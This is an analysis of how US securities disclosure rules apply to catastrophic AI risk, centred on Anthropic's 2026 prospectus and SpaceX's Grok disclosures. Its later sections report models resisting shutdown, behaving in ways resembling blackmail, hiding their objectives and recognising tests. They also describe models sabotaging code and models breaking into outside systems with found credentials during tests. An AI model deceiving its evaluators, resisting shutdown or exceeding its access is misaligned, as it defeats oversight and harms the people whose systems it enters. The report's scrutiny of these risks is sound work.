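A company that offers shares to the public must publish its risk warnings, and buyers who lose money can sue over anything important that it got wrong or left out. US securities law has no disclosure rule specific to catastrophic AI risk, so an AI developer that wants to list its shares has to work out what to disclose from the same rules that apply to companies in other industries.

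### The rule on risk factors

The central rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. It requires a company to discuss the material factors that make buying its shares speculative or risky (FindLaw, *(Item 105) Risk factors*). The company must explain each risk in plain English under a heading that adequately describes it. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must also put a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the document.

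Item 105 discourages warnings that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must put them at the end of its risk factor section. Human extinction is a general risk in the sense that it would end every business, but an AI developer's products, unlike a supermarket chain's, might cause it. To justify treating extinction as a specific risk, the developer has to explain how its models might escape control or help someone make a weapon. Investors also need this explanation to understand the danger.

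A company must also explain "how each risk affects the registrant", meaning the company itself, "or the securities being offered". If it warns about harm to the world, it must therefore explain how that harm would affect its business. State of AI predicted in early September 2026 that Anthropic would do this by writing about regulation, reputation and liability, and Anthropic largely did. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes a warning that models could outpace safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic had to state the effect on its business to comply with Item 105, though the wording can seem callous.

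### What counts as material

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in 1976, in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a case about what shareholders should have been told before voting to sell their company's assets. As the Court later restated the test, an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it significant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, tells jurors to ask whether the missing fact would have "significantly altered the total mix of information". Jurors must judge this by the circumstances at the time, so a disaster in 2030 would not by itself prove that a 2026 prospectus was inadequate.

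The total mix includes what investors already know. By the autumn of 2026, anyone who followed the news had probably heard that some AI researchers feared extinction, so mentioning the bare possibility in a prospectus might not have changed the mix much. Disclosing an unpublished test result that suggested extinction was more likely could change it a great deal. A company is therefore under more pressure to disclose what only it knows than to repeat what its chief executive has already published in essays.

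The leading case on events that may never happen is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger when it was, and shareholders who had sold too early sued. The court held that to decide whether a possible event is material, courts must weigh its probability against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity" (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). It rejected a rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure.

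A hypothetical AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 2 per cent chance each year of an incident that would halve its value, such as one of its models shutting down a national payments system. The expected loss is 2 per cent of $750 billion, or $15 billion a year. The table compares this with two other hypothetical risks.

| Event | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
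|---|---|---|---|
| A model incident halves the company's value | 2% | $750 billion | $15 billion |
| The company loses a copyright case | 30% | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| An incident bankrupts this company alone | 0.01% | $1.5 trillion | $150 million |

The model incident is much less likely than defeat in the copyright case, but its expected cost is five times as high. Because the risk recurs every year, an expected yearly loss of 1 per cent of the company's value can reduce what the shares are worth by much more than 1 per cent. Suppose investors had set the $1.5 trillion price without knowing about the risk, wanted a return of 10 per cent, and expected dividends to grow by 5 per cent a year. Under a standard valuation formula, the shares would be worth over a sixth less once investors allowed for the risk, a fall of more than $250 billion.

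Nobody can measure the 2 per cent the way an insurer measures the chance of a house fire. But even if the true figure is a tenth as high, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, and a company would struggle to justify leaving that out. It is less clear whether a company must disclose the risk of bankruptcy in the last row. The loss would be total, but the expected loss is 0.01 per cent of the company's value, and the Supreme Court set no threshold.

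### Why extinction fits the test badly

The risk of extinction may not be material, even though its magnitude is the largest possible, because the test is about a decision to buy or sell a particular share, and extinction gives investors little reason to prefer another one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone next year. An investor choosing between the AI developer and a supermarket chain loses everything either way, so the risk takes 1 per cent off the expected value of both shares and doesn't change which is the better buy. Bonds are no safer, since, as thezvi observed, Anthropic's stock and bonds "perform identically" if it kills everyone.

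Terrell (2021), in *Materiality In Review*, describes the purpose of securities law as giving investors enough information to decide intelligently whether to buy or sell. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers affect that decision much more directly than the end of humanity does. If an incident halves only an AI developer's value, for example, an investor would have done better to buy shares in a supermarket, which would keep most of their value. Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). He thought the more immediate question for investors was how misbehaving models would affect Anthropic's ability to grow.

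Information about extinction could stop the investor from buying shares in any company, even a supermarket, because if she might die within the year, she might rather spend the money on a holiday now. If this were enough to make extinction material, every listed company would have to warn about AI.

Most catastrophes would leave the markets open. If a terrorist used a model to make a virus that killed a million people, most businesses would keep operating, while the developer would face lawsuits and perhaps an order to shut down. The ordinary materiality test easily covers that risk. Many of the failures that could cause such a catastrophe, such as a model hiding its abilities from testers, could also lead to extinction. A company that explains these failures because they could hurt its business therefore tells investors much of what they need to know about the risk of extinction.

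The most convincing reply is that directors who believe their next model has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone may refuse to release it, which would cost this company's shareholders money but not the supermarket's. Even an investor who finds the fear absurd would want to know that the people running the company have it, and what test result would make them stop. So the directors' belief in extinction risk can be material even if extinction itself is not. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School seemed to make a similar point when he called the danger of AI outpacing safety "a governance issue".

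A developer's prospectus could comply with Item 105 and still leave out most of what a fund invested across the whole market stands to lose, because the rule requires the developer to explain only how a risk affects the developer itself. Suppose the incident at the hypothetical developer also costs other listed companies $5 trillion. A fund that holds 1 per cent of every listed company would lose $7.5 billion on the developer and $50 billion on the others.

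The Supreme Court's wording does not limit a reasonable investor's concerns to money, so a court could decide that she would want to know if her savings were funding something that might kill her. One counterargument is that a single investor's money would hardly change the odds of that happening. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also wants materiality to mean financial materiality, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). According to State of AI, competent lawyers could argue either that an extinction warning is the most material risk factor ever filed or that it is "a category error".

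### Liability for a false or incomplete prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives people who buy shares in a public offering an unusually strong right to sue. They must show that the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that it should have included. They generally do not have to show that they read the statement or that the company meant to mislead them. The company has almost no defence against a material error, but its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was accurate.

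Section 11 damages are poorly suited to a catastrophe. Buyers can recover no more than the offering price of their shares, and the company can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the misstatement or omission caused the price to fall. Victims who own no shares would have to sue under other laws. A large enough disaster could bankrupt the company before it paid anyone, and if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to bring a claim. Section 11 therefore gives companies the most reason to be accurate about incidents that are bad enough to hurt the share price but small enough to leave the company solvent.

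Investors have begun to sue over AI disclosures, though about more ordinary harm than catastrophic risk. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on lawsuits against company directors and officers, described a case in which shareholders allege that Reddit played down the damage Google's use of AI was doing to Reddit's business.

The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* protects companies from damages in private lawsuits over predictions, such as revenue forecasts and statements of management's plans, if they identified the predictions as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make them wrong. Even without those warnings, plaintiffs must prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement knowing it was false.

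But this safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it expressly excludes an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The usual explanation, which is not in the statute, is that a company going public has no record of public reports against which investors can check its forecasts, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Amanda Rose, a law professor, has told the SEC that the exclusion harms reasonable investors because in practice it stops nearly all companies from publishing management's projections when they go public. An AI developer going public might likewise withhold an honest estimate of how long a safety pause would last and what it would cost.

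The SEC could extend the safe harbour to IPOs by rule. Until it does, a company going public has to rely on "bespeaks caution", an older defence that judges developed, under which a prediction is generally not misleading if it comes with suitable warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that the exact standard varies between appeals courts and that private companies can use the defence too. The defence could therefore cover the kind of risk document that OpenAI gave to private investors in 2026. Neither the safe harbour nor this defence covers a false statement about something that has already happened.

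### Risks that have already happened

In 2018 Google discovered that a software fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already listed such problems among its risk factors as something that could happen. After the discovery, Alphabet filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue, ruling that a warning about a possible event can mislead investors if the event has already occurred.

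The same court reached a similar conclusion about Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The court held that the warning could be misleading even if the misuse had not yet hurt Facebook's business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Both of the lower court's rulings came before trial, so neither established that a company had deceived anyone.

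AI developers now face the same problem. After July 2026, Anthropic could not safely have described unauthorised access by its models as only a possibility, because it had disclosed three such incidents that occurred during testing. The disclosure gave the company some protection, since investors could find out about the incidents. But someone who read only the prospectus might still take "our models could gain access to other systems" to mean that they never had.

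It is harder to decide when a company should disclose a near miss. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server during a test and a filter stops it, one step towards a catastrophe has already happened. Under the reasoning in the Facebook case, the developer should not wait for customers to leave before it mentions the attempt. But a company that runs thousands of tests a day cannot list every blocked action, and investors would learn little if it did. A sensible standard is to disclose an attempt if it shows that a serious incident is more likely than investors would otherwise have thought.

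### When staff see a higher risk

Anthropic's public filing came less than two months after Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the extinction risk. A prospectus is not false just because an employee thinks a risk is greater than the prospectus suggests. A forecast about an unprecedented event is an opinion, and the Supreme Court explained how section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). An opinion can create liability if the company does not sincerely hold it, or if the company leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading. But a company's opinion does not imply that everyone there agrees. In the court's example, a company that says its conduct is lawful does not necessarily mislead investors by omitting one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior lawyers approved the conduct.

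As a recent recruit, Jacob Coxon resembles the junior lawyer. Hubinger is much more senior, and his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is closer to a statement of fact than to a forecast. A prospectus that implied Anthropic had such a plan would be hard to defend.

The chief executive's views matter most because he signs the registration statement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, according to KSAT. If a chief executive published such a warning and then signed a registration statement that called the danger remote, plaintiffs could use the warning to argue that he did not believe what he signed.

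A company can close such a gap by making the prospectus blunter or by asking its staff to keep quiet. The "gun-jumping" rules encourage silence because they tightly restrict what a company preparing an IPO can say outside the prospectus that could promote its shares. Atkins called these rules a "spider web" in May 2026, and the SEC was preparing proposals to change the IPO process, according to Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026). An employee's warning that the company's product may kill everyone is unlikely to promote the shares, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer that employees post nothing. The company still cannot legally stop employees from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC.

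### Why the lists are long

Few investors will refuse to buy shares because of one more warning in a long filing, but a missing warning can become the basis of a lawsuit. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* explains that lawyers therefore advise companies to list every hazard they can think of, so that they can use the legal defences for predictions and answer shareholders who sue after a widely publicised disaster. Lexis Practice Advisor, a guide for lawyers, recommends risk factors as a defence but cautions that disclosing them is "in itself, risky". For example, shareholders sued Alphabet and Facebook over the warnings themselves.

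The SEC wanted risk-factor sections to be much shorter than they are. In 1964 it advised companies selling speculative shares to write "short, concise paragraphs", according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a speech from February 2026, Atkins recalled that he and his fellow commissioners expected perhaps two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" when the SEC extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. He now calls the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary for sections longer than 15 pages. Many companies added the summary without cutting anything, and at many large companies the section grew.

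Hedging probably hides catastrophic risk more than the length of a filing does. A company can write that a model "could" resist being switched off and that its rent "could" rise, and readers can't tell which of the two worries the directors. A rough probability would help, but plaintiffs could attack it as a forecast, and the statutory safe harbour would not protect it in an IPO. A company is safest if it lists every danger in vague terms, so a mention of extinction is weak evidence that the directors worry about it.

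### The SEC's position on AI

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can recommend rules but not make them, asked for guidance on AI disclosures. It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report how they use it and, if material, its effect on their operations and customers. The committee adopted the recommendation by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Even this proposal was about AI's effect on ordinary business. *The D&O Diary* argued that the committee should also have asked companies to disclose the risks of using AI, including harm from other companies' AI.

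Atkins rejected the idea the same day, saying the SEC's rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Hester Peirce, another commissioner, worried that a rule about board oversight would push companies into setting up "a superfluous AI oversight function". Her concern is reasonable for a company that uses a chatbot to answer customers, but board oversight of AI is not superfluous at a company whose models have broken into other organisations' systems.

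In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, from January 2026, Atkins announced a review of the whole regulation to cut immaterial disclosure. In a speech the following month, he suggested two ways to change risk factor disclosure. The SEC or the company could keep a separate list of risks that apply to most businesses, and filings could refer to it. Or the SEC could protect companies that fail to disclose the effects of "publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies".

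A rule along those lines could let AI developers avoid warning investors about disasters that their own products cause. A virus made with a model's help, or a rogue model that disabled the banks, would affect most companies, so the developer could argue that it had no duty to warn about the effects. The SEC could prevent this by not applying the rule to companies that contribute to the event. For now, Item 105 still applies. The SEC had not formally proposed any change to the risk-factor rules by late November 2026, when Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) described reform of the risk requirements as still to follow.

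Atkins has said little about extinction warnings themselves. When CNBC asked about Anthropic's in late September 2026, he called it "an unusual type of disclosure" and said he had not seen one before, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*. He explained that SEC staff question companies about their disclosures before an IPO. The staff check whether investors have the information they need, not whether the shares are a good investment or the company's models are safe.

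Some of the SEC's other changes could make it harder for shareholders to act on a warning. In September 2025 it stopped blocking IPOs by companies that require shareholders to take securities claims to private arbitration, though Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, forbids such clauses. In September 2026, A&O Shearman reported, the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals to a vote in a company's own voting documents. Without that rule, investors who wanted an AI company to publish a catastrophic risk assessment would have to rely on state law and the company's own rules to get a vote.

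The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating what their AI can do, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers were completing them by hand. A developer that played down a danger could break the same rules against misleading investors. But proving that a company understated the risk of a disaster that has not happened is much harder than proving that workers secretly did a machine's work.

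## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but it wrote much more about how AI could hurt the company. It described specific ways its models and safeguards might fail and was much vaguer about extinction.

### From draft to public filing

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. It had not yet set a price or decided how many shares to sell. A draft was circulating among investors in late September, and Reuters reported on it. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October.

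The September draft already contained the warning about humanity and passages about models that resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Anthropic kept all of these over the next month, whatever the SEC's staff asked for. Evan Hubinger had published his estimate of the extinction risk about three weeks before Reuters described the draft. A lawyer could have added the warning in response during that time, but it could equally date from June.

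Press reports disagree about the length of the risk section because journalists counted different versions in different ways. Reuters found about 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of the September draft. For the public version, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives 93 pages out of 335, a total that probably includes material outside the main body. The proportions are similar, at 31 and 28 per cent. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

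Much of the risk section is about ordinary business. Its 80 pages in the draft cover Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers, for example, although the Los Angeles Times described them all as being about risks from the technology. Other risk factors in the public version include a shortage of computing power and local opposition to data centres.

### The sentence about humanity

Anthropic's main warning about extinction is a single 61-word sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It described the danger as greatest if people misuse the systems, copy them, turn them into weapons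 or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

This sentence describes a risk to humanity itself, but it refers to "sufficiently advanced AI systems", which any company might build, and does not use the word "we". Journalists who tried to imagine the warning in September were blunter. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) suggested "we might cause the end of civilization".

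Investors also cannot tell from the phrase "within our organization" whether the worried people are a few researchers or the executives selling the shares. Jacob Coxon had claimed that many senior people at AI companies express fear in private but tone down their language for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The prospectus's wording is cautious in the way he described, though it cannot confirm what anyone said in private.

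Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete", that people have already got around them, and that they may do so again. This makes the warning stronger, because the danger to humanity depends on whether safeguards are appropriate. An investor should therefore want to know how far today's safeguards fall short of what a much more capable model would need.

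### Models that resist or hide

Anthropic warned that models might try to preserve themselves by resisting shutdown, concealing or manipulating information, or blackmailing people. Mills reported that, according to Anthropic, AI models including its own have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Hindustan Times noted that the company's research has also found models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in controlled tests.

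Anthropic came closest to describing an AI takeover when it warned that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It added that even if another company's model caused the harm, the public backlash and new regulation "could adversely affect our business". This warning helps prospective investors see that a competitor's accident could hurt Anthropic, but it doesn't indicate how many people might die in that accident.

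Anthropic also admitted in the September draft that models may recognise its tests, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model does not copy itself to an outside server when a test gives it the chance, it may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Repeating the test will not settle which is true if the model recognises it every time.

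Nolan reported that Anthropic gives a related warning in the public version, that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". In the draft, the company had also warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that it might not notice them until after release.

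This may be the most important admission in the prospectus for readers worried about catastrophe, though it sounds less alarming than blackmail. It concerns Anthropic's knowledge of its own models, and the company's safety framework relies heavily on test results. If a dangerous model can pass the tests, Anthropic could follow its own rules and still release it.

### Models that build models

Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work, or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. CBS News added that models could pass their flaws on to their successors in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". The models could also do more work on their own than human reviewers can check.

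According to Anthropic's safety framework, the same kind of sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the prospectus, the company warned that models might end up "operating outside of our intended controls" and that its business could suffer if progress became too fast for it to evaluate new models. The framework is a better source than the prospectus for shareholders who want to know how this could affect everyone else.

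Automating AI research is also how Anthropic hopes to succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors therefore face a business risk if Anthropic automates its research too slowly, and a safety risk if it automates faster than people can check the results. A useful disclosure would explain what evidence would make Anthropic slow down and who would decide whether that evidence was good enough.

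### Weapons and uninsurable harm

Anthropic was more direct about weapons. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects future models to do the same. It cited cyberattacks that criminals have already carried out with AI, and warned that other misuse, including in biology, "could result in even greater harm".

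These passages describe risks to the public as well as to Anthropic, which wrote that it would suffer if its safeguards failed to prevent such misuse. The company also warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that "harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order".

Anthropic warned that insurers might lack both the capacity and the "expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident, which gives a rough idea of how large those losses could be. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and it needs much of that for computing power. If a disaster did $1 trillion of damage and insurers covered little of it, Anthropic could not pay the rest. Shareholders would lose their investment, and the victims would bear most of the cost.

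Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argued that the prospectus describes how AI could harm shareholders but omits how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. He proposed a separate "Public Risk Statement" and noted that Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. The weapons passage shows that his description is too sweeping. But a prospectus is poorly suited to explaining harm to outsiders, because the risk-factor rules concern harm to the company and its shares.

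His proposal would address catastrophic risk better with different examples. He suggested a person wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through overreliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. These harms are real, but none is close to a catastrophe. A public statement could instead include an estimate of how many people a failure of Anthropic's biological safeguards might kill, and an explanation of who would pay for damage that insurance did not cover.

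### The break-ins

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

Much of this had been public since the summer, but including it in the prospectus still helps investors, who might otherwise take the warnings about autonomous models as speculation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* noted that Anthropic cited the incidents as an example of how autonomy can lead to unintended results.

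Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. If that is right, the models were carrying out their assigned tasks in the wrong place, which is much less worrying than a model breaking into a system to gain power. But Anthropic also warned that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary software fault. It is still somewhat reassuring, because a model seeking power would probably have used its access differently from one trying to finish a test, and investigators could look for the difference.

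### What safety might cost

Investors learn from the prospectus that safety and growth can conflict, but not how much Anthropic spends on safety. Anthropic wrote that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. In the September draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and said it must divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff.

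Earlier in September, Anthropic had reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety. That figure excludes salaries, and the week may not have been typical. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on computing power to train and run its models. Six per cent of that would be about $440 million, but if the July share is a fair guide, safety probably received less, because much of the computing power went to serving customers.

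Anthropic's computing contracts are the best evidence about whether it could afford a long pause. Mills put its commitments at $750 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly. If the company misses certain payments, it could also default on other agreements and lose access to computing power.

Suppose Anthropic withheld its next model for a year because it could not show the model was safe. It could keep selling its existing models, but customers might move to a rival with a better one. From December 2026, its agreements with SpaceXAI alone are due to cost about $3.1 billion a month. A year of those payments would equal more than a quarter of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. The company could probably survive the year, but its directors would face great pressure to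 end the pause early.

thezvi thought Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but it will slow the pace of development only if the rest of the industry does too.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that it will sometimes accept a loss on principle. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reported that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection. But withholding a finished model from everyone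 would cost the company far more, because in this dispute it refused only certain uses by one customer and could go on selling the same models to others.

### Who would decide

Anthropic has several share classes, and the differences between them determine who could stop a dangerous release. The table combines accounts from thezvi and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Class | Main holders | What it gives them |
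|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One vote per share, 49.9% of the votes on ordinary matters in total, and a financial stake |
| N | Google, Amazon and a Public Benefit Fund | A financial stake but no vote; the shares become Class A when sold |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects and removes most of the directors, with no financial stake |
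| E | Employees | Votes on special matters, with no financial stake |

Each founder who stays with the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, four people could outvote all the public shareholders. The founders keep their 50.1 per cent even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. The Class F share will eventually expire, and the employees' Class E shares will expire with it.

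The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. According to thezvi, however, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, and it will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thought it looked more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. If he is right, the trust's lack of a financial stake protects the public less than it appears to. The trustees would lose no money by delaying a profitable model, but the founders might, because they each hold between 241 and 246 million Class A shares, including some options.

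Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares staff have pledged to charity. This may give more weight to people with less of their own money at stake, though a delay that lowered the share price would also reduce the value of their donations. Employees' understanding of catastrophic risk could therefore affect how they vote as well as whether they threaten to resign. However, they can vote only on special matters, so they have no general right to block a release.

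*Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers. This structure could protect the public if shareholders demanded the release of a dangerous model, but it would also protect the founders if they wanted to release one over shareholders' objections. Anthropic has a duty to balance profit against its public purpose, but investors cannot infer from this duty which should prevail when a safety test gives an ambiguous result.

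### Candour and understatement

Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid". The best evidence for her view is what Anthropic admitted about its own work, including that its safeguards are incomplete, that its models can help weapons developers, and that its tests may not reveal how a model really behaves. A company trying to look safe would leave these things out if it could. The length of the risk section is much weaker evidence. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

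David Hsu's criticism concerns power more than candour. He told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI", even though it concedes that safety may fall behind. Anthropic's wording supports this, since it says it wants to build the best models and admits that its safeguards may not keep up. The share structure supports his description of this as a governance issue, because investors who agree with him can avoid the shares but cannot buy enough of them to control the decision to join that race.

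thezvi's complaint was that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, while mostly treating alignment as an ordinary technical problem. On extinction he is right about the grammar, because the sentence begins "Concerns have been raised". Elsewhere Anthropic wrote directly about its own models, as when it stated that they write its code and have shown abilities useful for making weapons.

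Having evidence for those claims would not fully explain why Anthropic made them in its own voice but attributed the fear of extinction to unnamed people. Extinction is a forecast, but the company stated other forecasts as its own beliefs. It wrote, "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the world economy. It did hedge some of the benefits, writing for example that AI "could" speed up science "if managed well".

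Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told an Axios summit that there was a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly", as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported. Nolan put Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but Mint explained that the summit figure also covers the destabilisation of society and severe misuse.

Even on the broader definition, a 25 per cent chance is far more alarming than anything in the 61-word sentence, which gives no probability. Anthropic had legal reasons to omit a number, and it warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Those reasons do not explain why it was so vague about who is worried. It could have written that its chief executive has publicly described a substantial chance of disaster and that others at the company disagree about the odds.

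Mills is therefore right about the failures Anthropic described, and thezvi is right about extinction. An investor could learn a good deal from the risk section about how a model might deceive its testers, but not that Anthropic's CEO has put the chance of disaster as high as one in four.

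## How other AI developers describe the risk to shareholders

Hardly any company other than Anthropic has warned shareholders that its products might endanger humanity. Mills called Anthropic the first in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in describing its risks. Wang and Soni wrote that few, if any, public companies have suggested that their technology could cause human extinction. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all public companies that develop advanced AI. Neither article gives the number of filings its reporters checked, so they may have missed a warning in another company's annual report. But the SEC's chairman could not recall such a warning either.

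SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is the closest comparison to Anthropic. It took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares that June under the same disclosure rules that Anthropic faced in October.

### Grok and the law

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed eleven days before the shares began trading, has a long risk factor on the laws that apply to its AI products and to X (formerly Twitter). SpaceX lists the hazards of running them, including deepfakes, bias, toxicity, sycophancy (a chatbot flattering its user) and "AI deception".

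Those last two words are the closest this risk factor comes to mentioning AI takeover, and SpaceX does not explain them. They could refer to a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which California can treat as a critical safety incident, or to a chatbot that passes itself off as a person. The second, milder meaning is more likely because SpaceX put the words between sycophancy and consumer protection.

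SpaceX also named California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main American laws on catastrophic AI risk. It warned that restrictions under laws like these could raise its costs, delay or halt new systems, and force it to change or drop features. It did not say in this warning that the laws exist because a model might help someone kill more than 50 people.

SpaceX's revenue is far above SB 53's threshold for large developers. Shareholders should therefore be able to find more about xAI's own view of catastrophic risk in the summaries that California requires these developers to publish with new models.

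SpaceX was much more specific about the harm people already accuse its products of causing. It named Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes and conceded that they carry a heightened risk of explicit content and nonconsensual imagery. It disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised images of children. It also faced lawsuits over these allegations, and Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry into Grok. SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries and said this had happened before. A draft that Satter, Wang and Dastin described in April already contained the warning about markets.

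Shareholders could learn a good deal about sexualised images from this risk factor, but almost nothing about what a much more capable Grok might do. Critics such as Kayser-Bril make the opposite complaint about AI companies, that they talk about distant dangers to draw attention away from present ones.

In a separate risk factor on cyberattacks, SpaceX wrote that its AI exposes it to "increased and novel risks", including errors by AI agents and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It described stolen weights as a loss of valuable intellectual property. It did not mention that they also endanger the public, since a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

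### Rockets and satellites

SpaceX wrote explicitly about deaths in its risk factors on rockets. The table compares these with its risk factor on laws governing AI and X.

| | Rockets | AI products and X |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | In the heading of a risk factor | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Of a vehicle flying over populated land | Not mentioned |
| Specific incidents | Starship test flights that regulators classed as mishaps; a destroyed launch pad | Investigations and lawsuits over sexualised images; lost access to markets |
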